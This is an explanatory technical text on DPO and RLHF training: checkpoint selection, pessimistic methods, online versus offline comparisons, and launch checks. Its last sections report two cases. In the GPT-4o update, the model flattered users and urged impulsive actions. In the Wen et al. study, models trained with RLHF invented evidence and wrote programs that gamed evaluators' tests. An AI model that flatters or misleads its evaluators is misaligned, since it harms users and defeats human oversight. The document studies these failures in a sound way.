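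Two recipes from 2026 explicitly rank a task metric above the loss. *StageWell* (2026), a paper on a Chinese dataset for psychological support conversations, chose its SFT checkpoint by validation loss but held out no validation pairs for DPO. It saved a DPO checkpoint every 20 steps, and if the training loss kept falling after the evaluation metric had stopped improving, it took the checkpoint with the highest metric. It kept at most ten checkpoints, so if the software deletes the oldest first, as is common, they cover only the last 200 steps and an earlier peak would be lost. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement* saved a DPO checkpoint every 50 steps and chose by accuracy on a development set.

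Commercial tools don't always follow this practice. Together AI's fine-tuning service offers early stopping for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, according to its documentation page *Early stopping*. The feature is off unless the customer requests it. When it is on, the service by default ends the job after two evaluations in a row without a lower validation loss, then delivers the checkpoint with the lowest loss as the final model. This is the rule that failed for DPO in Barla and colleagues' experiments. Early stopping saves money because Together AI refunds the unused steps, but a DPO customer who cares more about quality would do better to leave it off and compare intermediate checkpoints.

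### Pessimism and coverage

Some researchers have instead tried to change DPO so that the choice of checkpoint matters less. Their main idea is pessimism, or judging a response by a low but plausible estimate of its quality. Suppose response A has a slightly higher estimated reward than response B, but B appears in many comparisons and A in hardly any. DPO favours A, while a pessimistic method favours B because the estimate for A could easily be wrong.

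In the theory, a policy's coverage coefficient is the average of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses, assuming that the reference model generated the data. A higher coefficient means that the data cover the policy less well. In the earlier four-response example, the reference model gives the safe response 50% of the time and the rare good one 5% of the time. A policy that always gives the safe response therefore has a coefficient of 1/0.5 = 2, while one that always gives the rare response has a coefficient of 1/0.05 = 20.

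A suitable pessimistic method has a single-policy guarantee, meaning that the number of comparisons it needs to do nearly as well as a target policy grows in proportion to that policy's own coefficient. For DPO, the number grows with the largest coefficient of any policy that training might reach, so a developer who only wants to match the safe policy needs enough data for a coefficient of 20 instead of 2. With real text, the largest coefficient can be enormous.

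Huang and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for χPO, whose extra χ² term limits how much probability an uncertain response can gain. If rewards lie between 0 and R, DPO's optimal policy can multiply a response's reference probability by up to about exp(R/β), while χPO's can multiply it by only about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 for DPO and 11 for χPO, so a response that the reference model gives once in a million times could reach about 2% under DPO but only about one in 90,000 under χPO.

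The choice of β still involves a trade-off. If ε² is the average squared error of the learned rewards on the reference model's responses and C is the target policy's coefficient, then, up to constant factors,

shortfall from the target policy ≤ √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

The second term is the performance lost to too much caution, and the third is the performance lost to over-optimisation. Their sum is lowest when β = ε/√C, but developers don't know C, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best β from data. A default β avoids this problem, but the number of comparisons needed then grows with C², so a coefficient of 20 contributes a factor of 400 instead of 20.

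The guarantee also assumes that the reference model wrote the responses, which is not true of UltraFeedback. Barla and colleagues simulated this mismatch with three responses. The best one made up 93% of the data, but the reference model almost never produced it. χPO treated its high estimated reward as unreliable and chose a worse response.

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as judge. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

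| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerated a bad choice of β or training length far better than DPO did. At DPO's best setting, though, the two were within the margin of error. In a separate two-epoch run, DPO peaked after about half an epoch, so picking a checkpoint from the middle of the run might have narrowed the gap further. χPO did not remove the need to stop, because its win rate at β = 0.05 fell by more than eight points between one epoch and four.

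A likelihood term like Meta's is another possible way to add pessimism. Earlier work proved a single-policy guarantee for DPO with such a term, but Huang and colleagues show that the proof relies on an assumption that language models don't meet, and that the guarantee can fail without it. The term may still help in practice, as it did in the *GroupDPO* runs.

### An ensemble that has to agree

PEPO, a method from Barla and colleagues, doesn't require the reference model to have generated the responses in the preference data. It divides the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. The policies share one frozen language model and differ only in small sets of added weights (LoRA), so an extra policy needs little memory. Because no two policies train on the same pairs, they are unlikely to overrate the same response by chance.

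To combine them, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any policy gives a response, then rescales so that the results add up to one. (The full formula also includes a correction for each policy.) Suppose two policies give three responses these probabilities:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Policy 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Lowest | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
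| After rescaling | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Both policies assign the first response a high probability, so its probability rises. The other two responses lose most of the extra probability that only one policy gave them.

Nobody can rescale the probabilities over every possible text, but rejection sampling can still draw from the combined policy exactly. One policy writes a response, and the system accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that response, divided by the probability from the policy that wrote it. In the example, it would accept 70% of responses. The policies agree much less on long answers, and acceptance fell towards zero as training continued. Evaluating the 805 prompts this way took about 80 hours on an A100. In most experiments, the team therefore took the lowest probability token by token, which cut the time to 1.25 hours. Every policy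 still has to process every token, so each answer needs more computation than one from a single DPO model.

With enough policies (three for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models), PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off instead of falling. The table shows each method's best-epoch win rate against the starting model.

| | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
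| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts. But each result is from a single training run, and UltraFeedback violates the assumptions behind the other two methods.

The evidence that PEPO works on language models is experimental, because its proof covers only a finite list of prompts and responses and requires far more policies than the experiments used. The proof requires at least 3.5 × log(prompts × responses² / δ) policies, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For one prompt, three responses and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to 19. The experiments used at most four, and in the 7-billion-parameter models, using more than two lowered the win rate because each policy had less data to learn from.

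PEPO's policies can still share any error that occurs throughout the labels, as could Anthropic's two reward models, which were trained on separate halves of the data. PEPO also produces a set of policies instead of one checkpoint, so developers can use it only as the last stage of training.

### A selection procedure

For most developers, judging the checkpoints of an ordinary DPO run is simpler than running an ensemble. The evidence supports a procedure like this:

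1. Before training, set aside three groups of prompts that don't appear in the preference data: about 200 for screening, 800 for confirmation and 800 for a final test. Include requests the model should refuse, since DPO has reduced refusals without any sign of trouble in the loss.
2. Save checkpoints from early in the first epoch and keep all of them until the selection is finished. The best point was about half an epoch in Huang and colleagues' DPO runs and three epochs in Zephyr's.
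3. Record the validation loss, KL divergence and answer length. Use sudden changes as a reason to read some answers, but don't choose a checkpoint by the loss.
4. Generate answers to the screening prompts from about ten checkpoints and have a judge compare them with the SFT model's answers. If possible, use a judge that did not label the training data.
5. Take the best three and repeat the comparison on the confirmation prompts. If the differences are within the margin of error, choose the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence, because the extra drift has bought nothing measurable.
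6. Compare the chosen checkpoint with the SFT model once on the final test prompts, using human raters or a judge that played no part in the selection.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, generation and judging for all six steps would take a little over three hours at the speed Barla and colleagues report for a GH200. That is less time than one epoch of training takes. The estimate excludes human ratings.

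Fresh prompts are necessary because the top score in any comparison is partly due to luck. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of their ten scores on 200 prompts would be about 5 points too high on average. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint makes the errors similar, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

The last step also changes the judge because fresh prompts don't correct a judge's bias. A judge biased towards long answers will favour the checkpoint with the longest ones on any set of prompts. If the chosen checkpoint fails the final test, the developer needs new test prompts before trying the runner-up, because reusing the old ones would make them part of the selection process.

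## Reinforcement learning and DPO compared on the same preference data

A DPO run and an RLHF run can start from the same SFT model and the same labelled pairs. The RLHF run also trains on responses that the policy generates, but a reward model fitted to the same pairs scores them, so they add no human judgements. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) point out in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that, under information theory, passing data through a model can't increase the information in the data.

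RLHF has usually done better than DPO, although on that reasoning the two methods should do about equally well. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation runs, for example, GRPO beat DPO with all four models, by between half a point and 16 points. Researchers disagree about the gap's cause and its size in a fair comparison. They call training on the policy's latest responses "online" and training on a fixed dataset "offline".

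### Three comparisons from 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained Llama 2 7B with DPO and with PPO on Anthropic's assistant conversations. A reward model not used in training gave the DPO policy an average score of 0.611 and the PPO policy 0.718. GPT-4 judged PPO's answer better in 42% of direct comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

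The gap was much wider on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO 55.4%. Much of DPO's deficit arose because the SFT model had been trained on general instructions that were very different from the preference pairs. Further supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses raised DPO to 71.8%. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs with two safe responses raised it to 95.8%, though the answers became much less helpful. Four rounds of DPO on newly generated responses, labelled by a reward model, reached 99.9%, but the answers were still less helpful than PPO's.

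PPO needed careful tuning to beat DPO. Xu and colleagues normalised the advantages (how much better each response did than expected), used large batches and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy. On introductory problems from APPS, a programming benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% within five attempts before reinforcement learning. Basic PPO reduced this to 18.0%, and PPO with all three changes raised it to 44.4%. Iterated DPO scored 34.2%, so a team that tried only basic PPO would have concluded that DPO was better.

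The programming experiments, however, didn't train the two methods on the same data. PPO received a reward whenever a program passed all its tests, while DPO learned from pairs of correct and incorrect programs. On CodeContests, a harder benchmark, DPO's pass rate fell from the SFT model's 15.2% to zero after one epoch, and the model wrote many meaningless snippets. PPO reached 22.4%. DPO failed badly on fixed examples, but these results give little evidence of how well PPO would have done with a reward model trained on those examples.

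Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used the same labelled data for both methods. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on five datasets, each cut to at most 60,908 pairs, and averaged its scores over 11 benchmarks. The SFT model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's conversations | 57.8 | 57.9 |
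| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on all five datasets, but by only 0.7 points on average. The choice of dataset mattered far more, since DPO on UltraFeedback scored 6.3 points higher than DPO on Chatbot Arena. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its average gain of 2.3 points in safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO had made the model much less safe. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differed by less than a point, and PPO scored higher only on StackExchange.

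The comparison also depends on when each run stops. Ivison and colleagues found that longer PPO training improved results on AlpacaEval but lowered them on GSM8K and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. A longer PPO run could therefore have changed the size of the gap between PPO and DPO and, on some benchmarks, which method scored higher.

### The comparison at equal KL

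*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, a study from Google DeepMind, avoids this problem by comparing checkpoints at the same KL divergence. Both the online and offline runs use the IPO loss, so the study tests the source of the responses, not PPO against DPO. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs and judged the results. The offline runs trained directly on those pairs, while the online runs trained on fresh responses ranked by a preference model fitted to the same pairs. The policies and the preference model each had 770 million parameters.

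As KL increased, quality rose and then fell under both online and offline training. Online training generally gave a higher win rate at the same KL, and its peak was higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on two. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap, because the team pooled offline results over several learning rates, values of β and run lengths, but used a single setting for online training.

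Used as classifiers, the offline policies ranked between 60% and 70% of the pairs in the dataset correctly, while the online policies stayed slightly below 50%, no better than guessing. The offline policies nevertheless wrote worse responses. Online training keeps moving a policy to new kinds of response, so it does little to improve the policy's ranking of old ones. A developer who chose between the two policies by ranking accuracy would have picked the one that wrote worse responses, which fits the lack of correlation that Rafailov and colleagues found for DPO.

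The gap narrowed slowly as the policies grew to 11 billion parameters but did not close, and the peaks stayed at about the same KL.

### Does the data cover enough responses?

Song and colleagues explain the gap by coverage. Their guarantee for DPO requires a constant C such that, for every policy π and every response y,

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

Here the reference model is treated as the source of the data. For any given response, some policy puts all its probability on it, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. C must then be at least as large as the number of possible responses, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

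For RLHF, the bound has to hold only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference, because the penalty on the policy's own samples excludes policies further away. If reward scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.1, that limit is 20 nats. If this account is right, DPO should improve when training also includes a check on the policy's own samples, and Song and colleagues did raise DPO's win rate by adding a KL penalty computed on those samples. The account is also consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that DPO benefits from first fine-tuning the starting model on responses from the preference data.

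A simpler version of the idea is that online training wins because it sees a wider variety of responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* tested this directly:

1. Run online training and save every pair of responses, with its label.
2. Shuffle the saved pairs into a random order.
3. Train a new policy offline on the shuffled pairs.

Without shuffling, the new run would repeat the online run almost exactly. When the data was shuffled, the policy still trained on the same responses and labels, but it did little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came much closer to online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm.

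Variety alone therefore doesn't explain the gap under IPO. But the test doesn't rule out Song and colleagues' argument about the missing KL penalty. IPO's loss, like DPO's at small margins, contains a squared margin that acts as a KL penalty when both responses are fresh samples from the policy. After shuffling, most pairs come from earlier or later versions of the policy, so this term no longer restrains drift on the responses the policy currently writes. This could matter even at equal KL, because a working penalty discourages drift that doesn't increase reward.

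In offline training, the source of the responses mattered more than their quality. When the DeepMind team took both responses in each pair from a fully trained online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the SFT model. It worked better when at least one response came from the SFT model, which is the new policy's starting point.

The result also depends on the loss. The team repeated the test with ordinary fine-tuning on the better response in each pair, which does not train the model against the worse one. With this loss, shuffled data gave about the same results as online training, so variety may be a good explanation in this case.

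### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues (2025) propose in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the difference comes from what each method has to learn. A reward model only has to recognise a good response, while a policy has to write one. If recognising quality is the simpler task, a reward model can learn it from a modest number of preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal under some simple reward model. DPO searches among all policies, including those whose implicit reward is very complicated, so it needs more data. On this account, RLHF has the advantage because it chooses from a smaller set of policies, not because it creates new information.

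If this is right, a reward model should judge new responses better than a DPO policy trained on the same pairs, and online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is as hard as writing.

The evidence supports the prediction about judging. In the DeepMind experiments, the separate preference model was more accurate than either kind of policy on responses from the online run, although its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data. That fall helps explain why the online runs over-optimised. Zhang and colleagues had a reward model and a DPO policy pick the best and worst of 2 to 16 responses, and the reward model was more accurate at every number of responses.

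They also trained the DPO policy and the reward model on random labels. The policy memorised them almost perfectly, while the reward model stayed at chance. They attribute this to the size of the last layer, which has about 2,000 weights in a reward model based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and about 103 million in the policy. But the other layers are the same size in both, and large networks can usually memorise random labels if they train for long enough, so the reward model may only memorise more slowly. That could still be an advantage when training lasts only an epoch or so.

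### Are the labels too certain?

A preference label records which response won, but not how clearly. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a reward model on the pairs and use its estimates as soft labels for DPO. If p is the estimated probability that the preferred response wins, the target for the pair is

q = α + (1 − α)·p

where α sets how much weight the original label keeps. At α = 1, the method is ordinary DPO. The strength of the push on the pair is

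β · (q − σ(β·m))

Suppose p is 0.7, α is 0 and β is 0.05. The push reaches zero when σ(β·m) is 0.7, at a margin of about 17, and reverses if the margin grows further. In ordinary DPO q is always 1, so the push shrinks but never stops. Soft labels remove the incentive for an infinite margin, which Azar and colleagues criticised, and require no new responses.

If hard labels cause the gap, soft labels on the same fixed pairs should close it. The team tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and about 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's conversations, with a gold reward model as judge. Each win rate in the table is the average of two win rates, one against the SFT model's responses and one against the preferred responses in the data. The iterated runs had three rounds, each with new responses to a third of the prompts.

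| Method | Source of labels | Win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Original labels | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DPO | Soft labels from a reward model | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterated DPO | The policy's implicit reward | 66.8% | not given |
| Iterated DPO | Hard labels from a reward model | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |
| Iterated DPO | Soft labels from a reward model | 74.3% | not given |

Soft labels closed half the gap between DPO and ordinary iterated DPO. The paper calls soft-label DPO and iterated DPO comparable, but a difference of almost five points remained. Using fresh responses without a separate reward model improved the result by 3.5 points, and adding the reward model brought another 5.9, so the gap had at least two causes in this experiment. These results come from one small model on one dataset, so the relative sizes of the gains may differ elsewhere.

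The advantage of fresh responses also depended on the quality of the labels. When the team flipped each label with a probability of 30%, soft-label DPO won 59.6% of comparisons, iterated DPO 54.4% and ordinary DPO 49.1%. At 45%, iterated DPO won only 11.3%, compared with 37.6% for ordinary DPO. Iterated DPO treats the reward model's predictions as certain and trains on its mistakes in every round. When preferences are very noisy, a developer may be safer training on the original pairs.

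### Refreshing the responses during DPO

DPO can also train on fresh responses, so experiments can test whether its loss or its stale data hurts performance more. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often they copied the latest weights to the model that generates the responses. In offline DPO they never updated that model, so every response came from the starting model. In semi-online DPO they updated it every 5, 10 or 100 training steps, and in online DPO at every step. They compared these variants with GRPO, which was also fully online.

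For maths problems, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair contained a correct response and an incorrect one. For requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, a reward model scored the answers, and each pair contained the highest-scoring response and the lowest. GPT-4o judged the responses in the table's two instruction-following tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
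|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Using fresh responses mattered more than the choice of loss. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on MATH-500 and 23 on AlpacaEval 2. It differed from GRPO by less than 4 points on every test, and each method won some. Slightly out-of-date responses worked nearly as well as fresh ones, which agrees with the DeepMind experiments, where light shuffling did no harm.

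The same program or reward model supplied the labels in every run, including offline DPO, so better labelling can't explain why refreshed responses helped here. Hard labels also didn't seem to hurt much, since GRPO used the reward model's actual scores and DPO learned only which response had scored higher, yet they did about equally well. This is consistent with the benefits that Zhang and colleagues found for a reward model and soft labels, because their ordinary DPO runs had neither.

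The maths comparison is flawed because the semi-online and online DPO runs updated the reference model along with the model that wrote the responses, whereas the offline run kept it fixed. Every method kept its reference model fixed in the instruction-following runs, so that comparison is cleaner, and the gap was larger there.

Refreshing the responses made DPO harder to control. Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO training often diverged suddenly. They reduced this by raising epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser that keeps it from taking large steps when the gradient is close to zero. On the instruction-following task, refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable to use. The 1,000 prompts filled only 32 steps, so the policy would have gone through all of them about three times between refreshes.

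In maths, keeping the reference model fixed during online DPO risked a collapse in answer length, and validation reward fell with it. Short answers were more likely to be correct early in training, and the policy apparently learned to make its answers too short. Ackermann and colleagues had found that resetting the reference hardly affected DPO on fixed pairs, so resets may help only when the pairs change with the policy. On the instruction-following task, answers grew longer instead, because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. The team therefore chose checkpoints by their length-corrected reward on about 470 held-out prompts.

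That measure could not detect worse performance on other tasks. Online DPO on the ChatGPT requests alone raised the model's instruction-following scores but lowered its MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both tasks from the start gave a MATH-500 score of 57.3 and slightly better instruction-following than training on the requests alone.

### Cost, simplicity and signs of decline

DPO on fixed pairs is much simpler to run than PPO, since it needs no reward model, value model or text generation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, iterated DPO took almost three times as long as ordinary DPO. If the responses are refreshed only occasionally, other machines can generate many of them in parallel between updates, which saves some of the extra time.

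A developer can spend the saved time on better data or more DPO runs. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, a better dataset helped several times as much as switching to PPO. Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning can use prompts without labelled responses. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from GSM8K's training set, PPO raised Tulu 2's accuracy on that benchmark from 46% to 62%. When the team added maths and coding prompts to the PPO run for a Llama 3 8B model, however, its average score fell from 65.8 to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

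DPO on good data therefore seems a reasonable choice for a first preference-trained model. A team with a reward model it trusts could next try refreshing the responses, which may bring most of the benefit of full reinforcement learning.

The table compares DPO on fixed pairs with RLHF. If DPO uses refreshed responses, most of the RLHF column also applies to it. The time in the last row is Barla and colleagues' figure for 805 answers from an 8-billion-parameter model on a GH200 GPU.

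| | RLHF with PPO or GRPO | DPO on fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Responses sampled in training | New ones from the current policy | None |
| Where drift is measured | On the policy's own responses, during training | On the dataset's responses only; measuring KL takes separate sampling |
| Possible signs of decline | A held-out reward model's score levels off, outlier responses become common, or the gradient norm jumps | Answers suddenly lengthen, or preferred responses lose probability unusually fast |
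| Unreliable signs | Proxy reward | Training loss, validation loss and ranking accuracy |
| Cost of evaluating a checkpoint | About 30 minutes to write and judge new answers; KL is already in the training log | About 30 minutes to write and judge new answers, which can also serve to estimate KL |

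## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the checks before release

When a company updates a deployed model, it chooses between a newly trained checkpoint and the one its customers already use. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new checkpoint of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI then described in unusual detail how it had trained and checked the model, so this is the best-documented case of a company choosing the wrong checkpoint for a deployed product.

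### The update and its withdrawal

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025. It finished the rollout the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please users not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

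Staff monitored early use over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### A new reward signal

OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals. These include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data.

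OpenAI's first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much attention to short-term feedback. In its longer post of 2 May, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that it believed the changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

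An invented example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail when combined. Suppose a candid reply scores 1 point more than a flattering one, and two training changes each reduce this lead by 0.6. The candid reply still leads by 0.4 after either change alone, but trails by 0.2 after both. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, training multiplies the ratio of candid to flattering probability by exp(lead/β). If β is 0.1, either change alone leaves the ratio about 55 times higher than in the reference model, while both together make it about 7 times lower.

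The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably recorded accurately what users liked in the moment. In that respect, the case resembles that of the 2019 summarisation models that copied text, and for the same reasons a KL penalty is poorly suited to preventing flattery.

It is less clear whether this was over-optimisation in the sense that the model improved and then got worse during training. OpenAI's posts describe no intermediate checkpoints and give no KL divergence, so nobody outside the company can tell whether stopping the same run earlier would have produced a better model.

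### What each check measured

The candidate went through four kinds of check before release.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |
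| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking to the model | Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off |

The offline evaluations missed the update's sycophancy largely because none of the checks before launch specifically tracked it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not yet made that work part of the launch process.

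The A/B test had a different weakness. It counted the same kind of feedback that the training had just started to reward, and a policy that has learned to earn thumbs-up will usually do well in a test that counts them. Two reward models that share an error similarly agree on the responses it affects.

Testing the update on more users would not have helped, because a larger sample reduces noise but not bias. Suppose that the old model has a true quality of 1.0 and the new one 0.6, but that flattery adds 0.2 to users' ratings of the old model and 0.9 to their ratings of the new one. The average ratings are then 1.2 and 1.5. If the measured difference has a standard error of 0.3, the new model gets the higher rating in 84% of tests, even though it is worse. With ten times as many users, the standard error falls to 0.09 and the new model gets the higher rating in 99.9% of tests.

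The expert testers knew the Model Spec well. It explicitly discourages sycophancy, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on these impressions. It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

That judgement is easier with hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine. If they voiced doubts about 80% of bad updates and 40% of good ones, and one update in ten was bad, a doubt would raise the chance of a bad update only from 10% to 18%. That might not justify cancelling a launch, but it would justify a short delay to read a few hundred replies and find out what the testers had noticed. The delay would have been far less disruptive than the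 rollback.

### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

OpenAI has internal records of the dates, the added reward signal, the results of the checks and the reasons for launching, and it states them without qualification. Its explanation of the cause is an inference, which the company marks with phrases such as "we believe" and "early assessment". It is even more cautious about memory, saying that it saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but found no evidence of a broad effect.

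OpenAI could have tested this directly by retraining the model without the thumbs signal, restoring the other changes one at a time, and measuring sycophancy in each version, but it reports no such experiment. Its explanation is plausible, but the posts can't show how much of the shift came from user feedback rather than the other changes.

Outsiders can add little on this point because they have no access to the training runs. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), for example, relies on publicly reported information. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison had criticised OpenAI's first post as thin, but in his note *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), he compared the longer post to a good engineering report on a service outage.

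### The changed launch rules

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes run an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before release.

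The permission to overrule an A/B test is probably the most important of these changes, since it addresses the decision that went wrong. Sycophancy tests would catch the same problem again but not an unfamiliar one. An alpha phase would only repeat the A/B test on a smaller scale if the volunteers just pressed thumbs-up, but written comments could reveal something that the reward doesn't measure.

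In the first post, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could correct for replies that please users at first and disappoint them later, but it would not correct for flattery that they keep enjoying.

### A controlled experiment on approval and correctness

OpenAI could not say how its users' approval related to the true quality of the answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both approval and quality in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers.

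In one task, the model answered questions from QuALITY about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs for problems from APPS, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem, 34 on average. The policies were 7-billion-parameter models trained with PPO after supervised fine-tuning.

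The team tried two reward models on QuALITY. A general one was trained on people's preferences in Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and a task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so it imitated its evaluators, who in a pilot study had checked programs mainly by writing two or three simple tests. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, so this part of the study is RLHF only in a loose sense.

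This simple reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The full set of tests, which defined correctness, correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. The reward predicted people's approval better than correctness did, partly because it missed some of the same errors they missed.

For the main comparison, the team recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering and 10 students who could program in Python. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning on 250 questions per dataset, without knowing which model had written them. They had three minutes for each QuALITY answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The false approvals in the table are the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only questions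 that both models got wrong.

| | QuALITY, general reward | QuALITY, task-specific reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' errors | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approvals | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In all three cases, a developer who chose between the two checkpoints by approval would have picked the trained one, even though its correctness had barely improved and its mistakes were harder to spot. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

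The trained models defended wrong answers by inventing more convincing evidence and making more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the evaluator tried. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

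Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so careless judging doesn't explain the result. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, but the APPS result came from only ten programmers and was barely significant (p = 0.049).

The team also trained the same models with true correctness as the reward, a kind of comparison missing from OpenAI's account, and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and false approvals increased much less than under the flawed rewards. This is good evidence that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

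The time limits restrict how far the findings apply. Reading a 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour at normal speed, so evaluators with three minutes could only have skimmed it. Experts with more time might have caught many more of the errors. But three minutes is far longer than a ChatGPT user spends on a thumbs-up. The study also compares only the start and end of training, so it does not show when false approvals began to rise.

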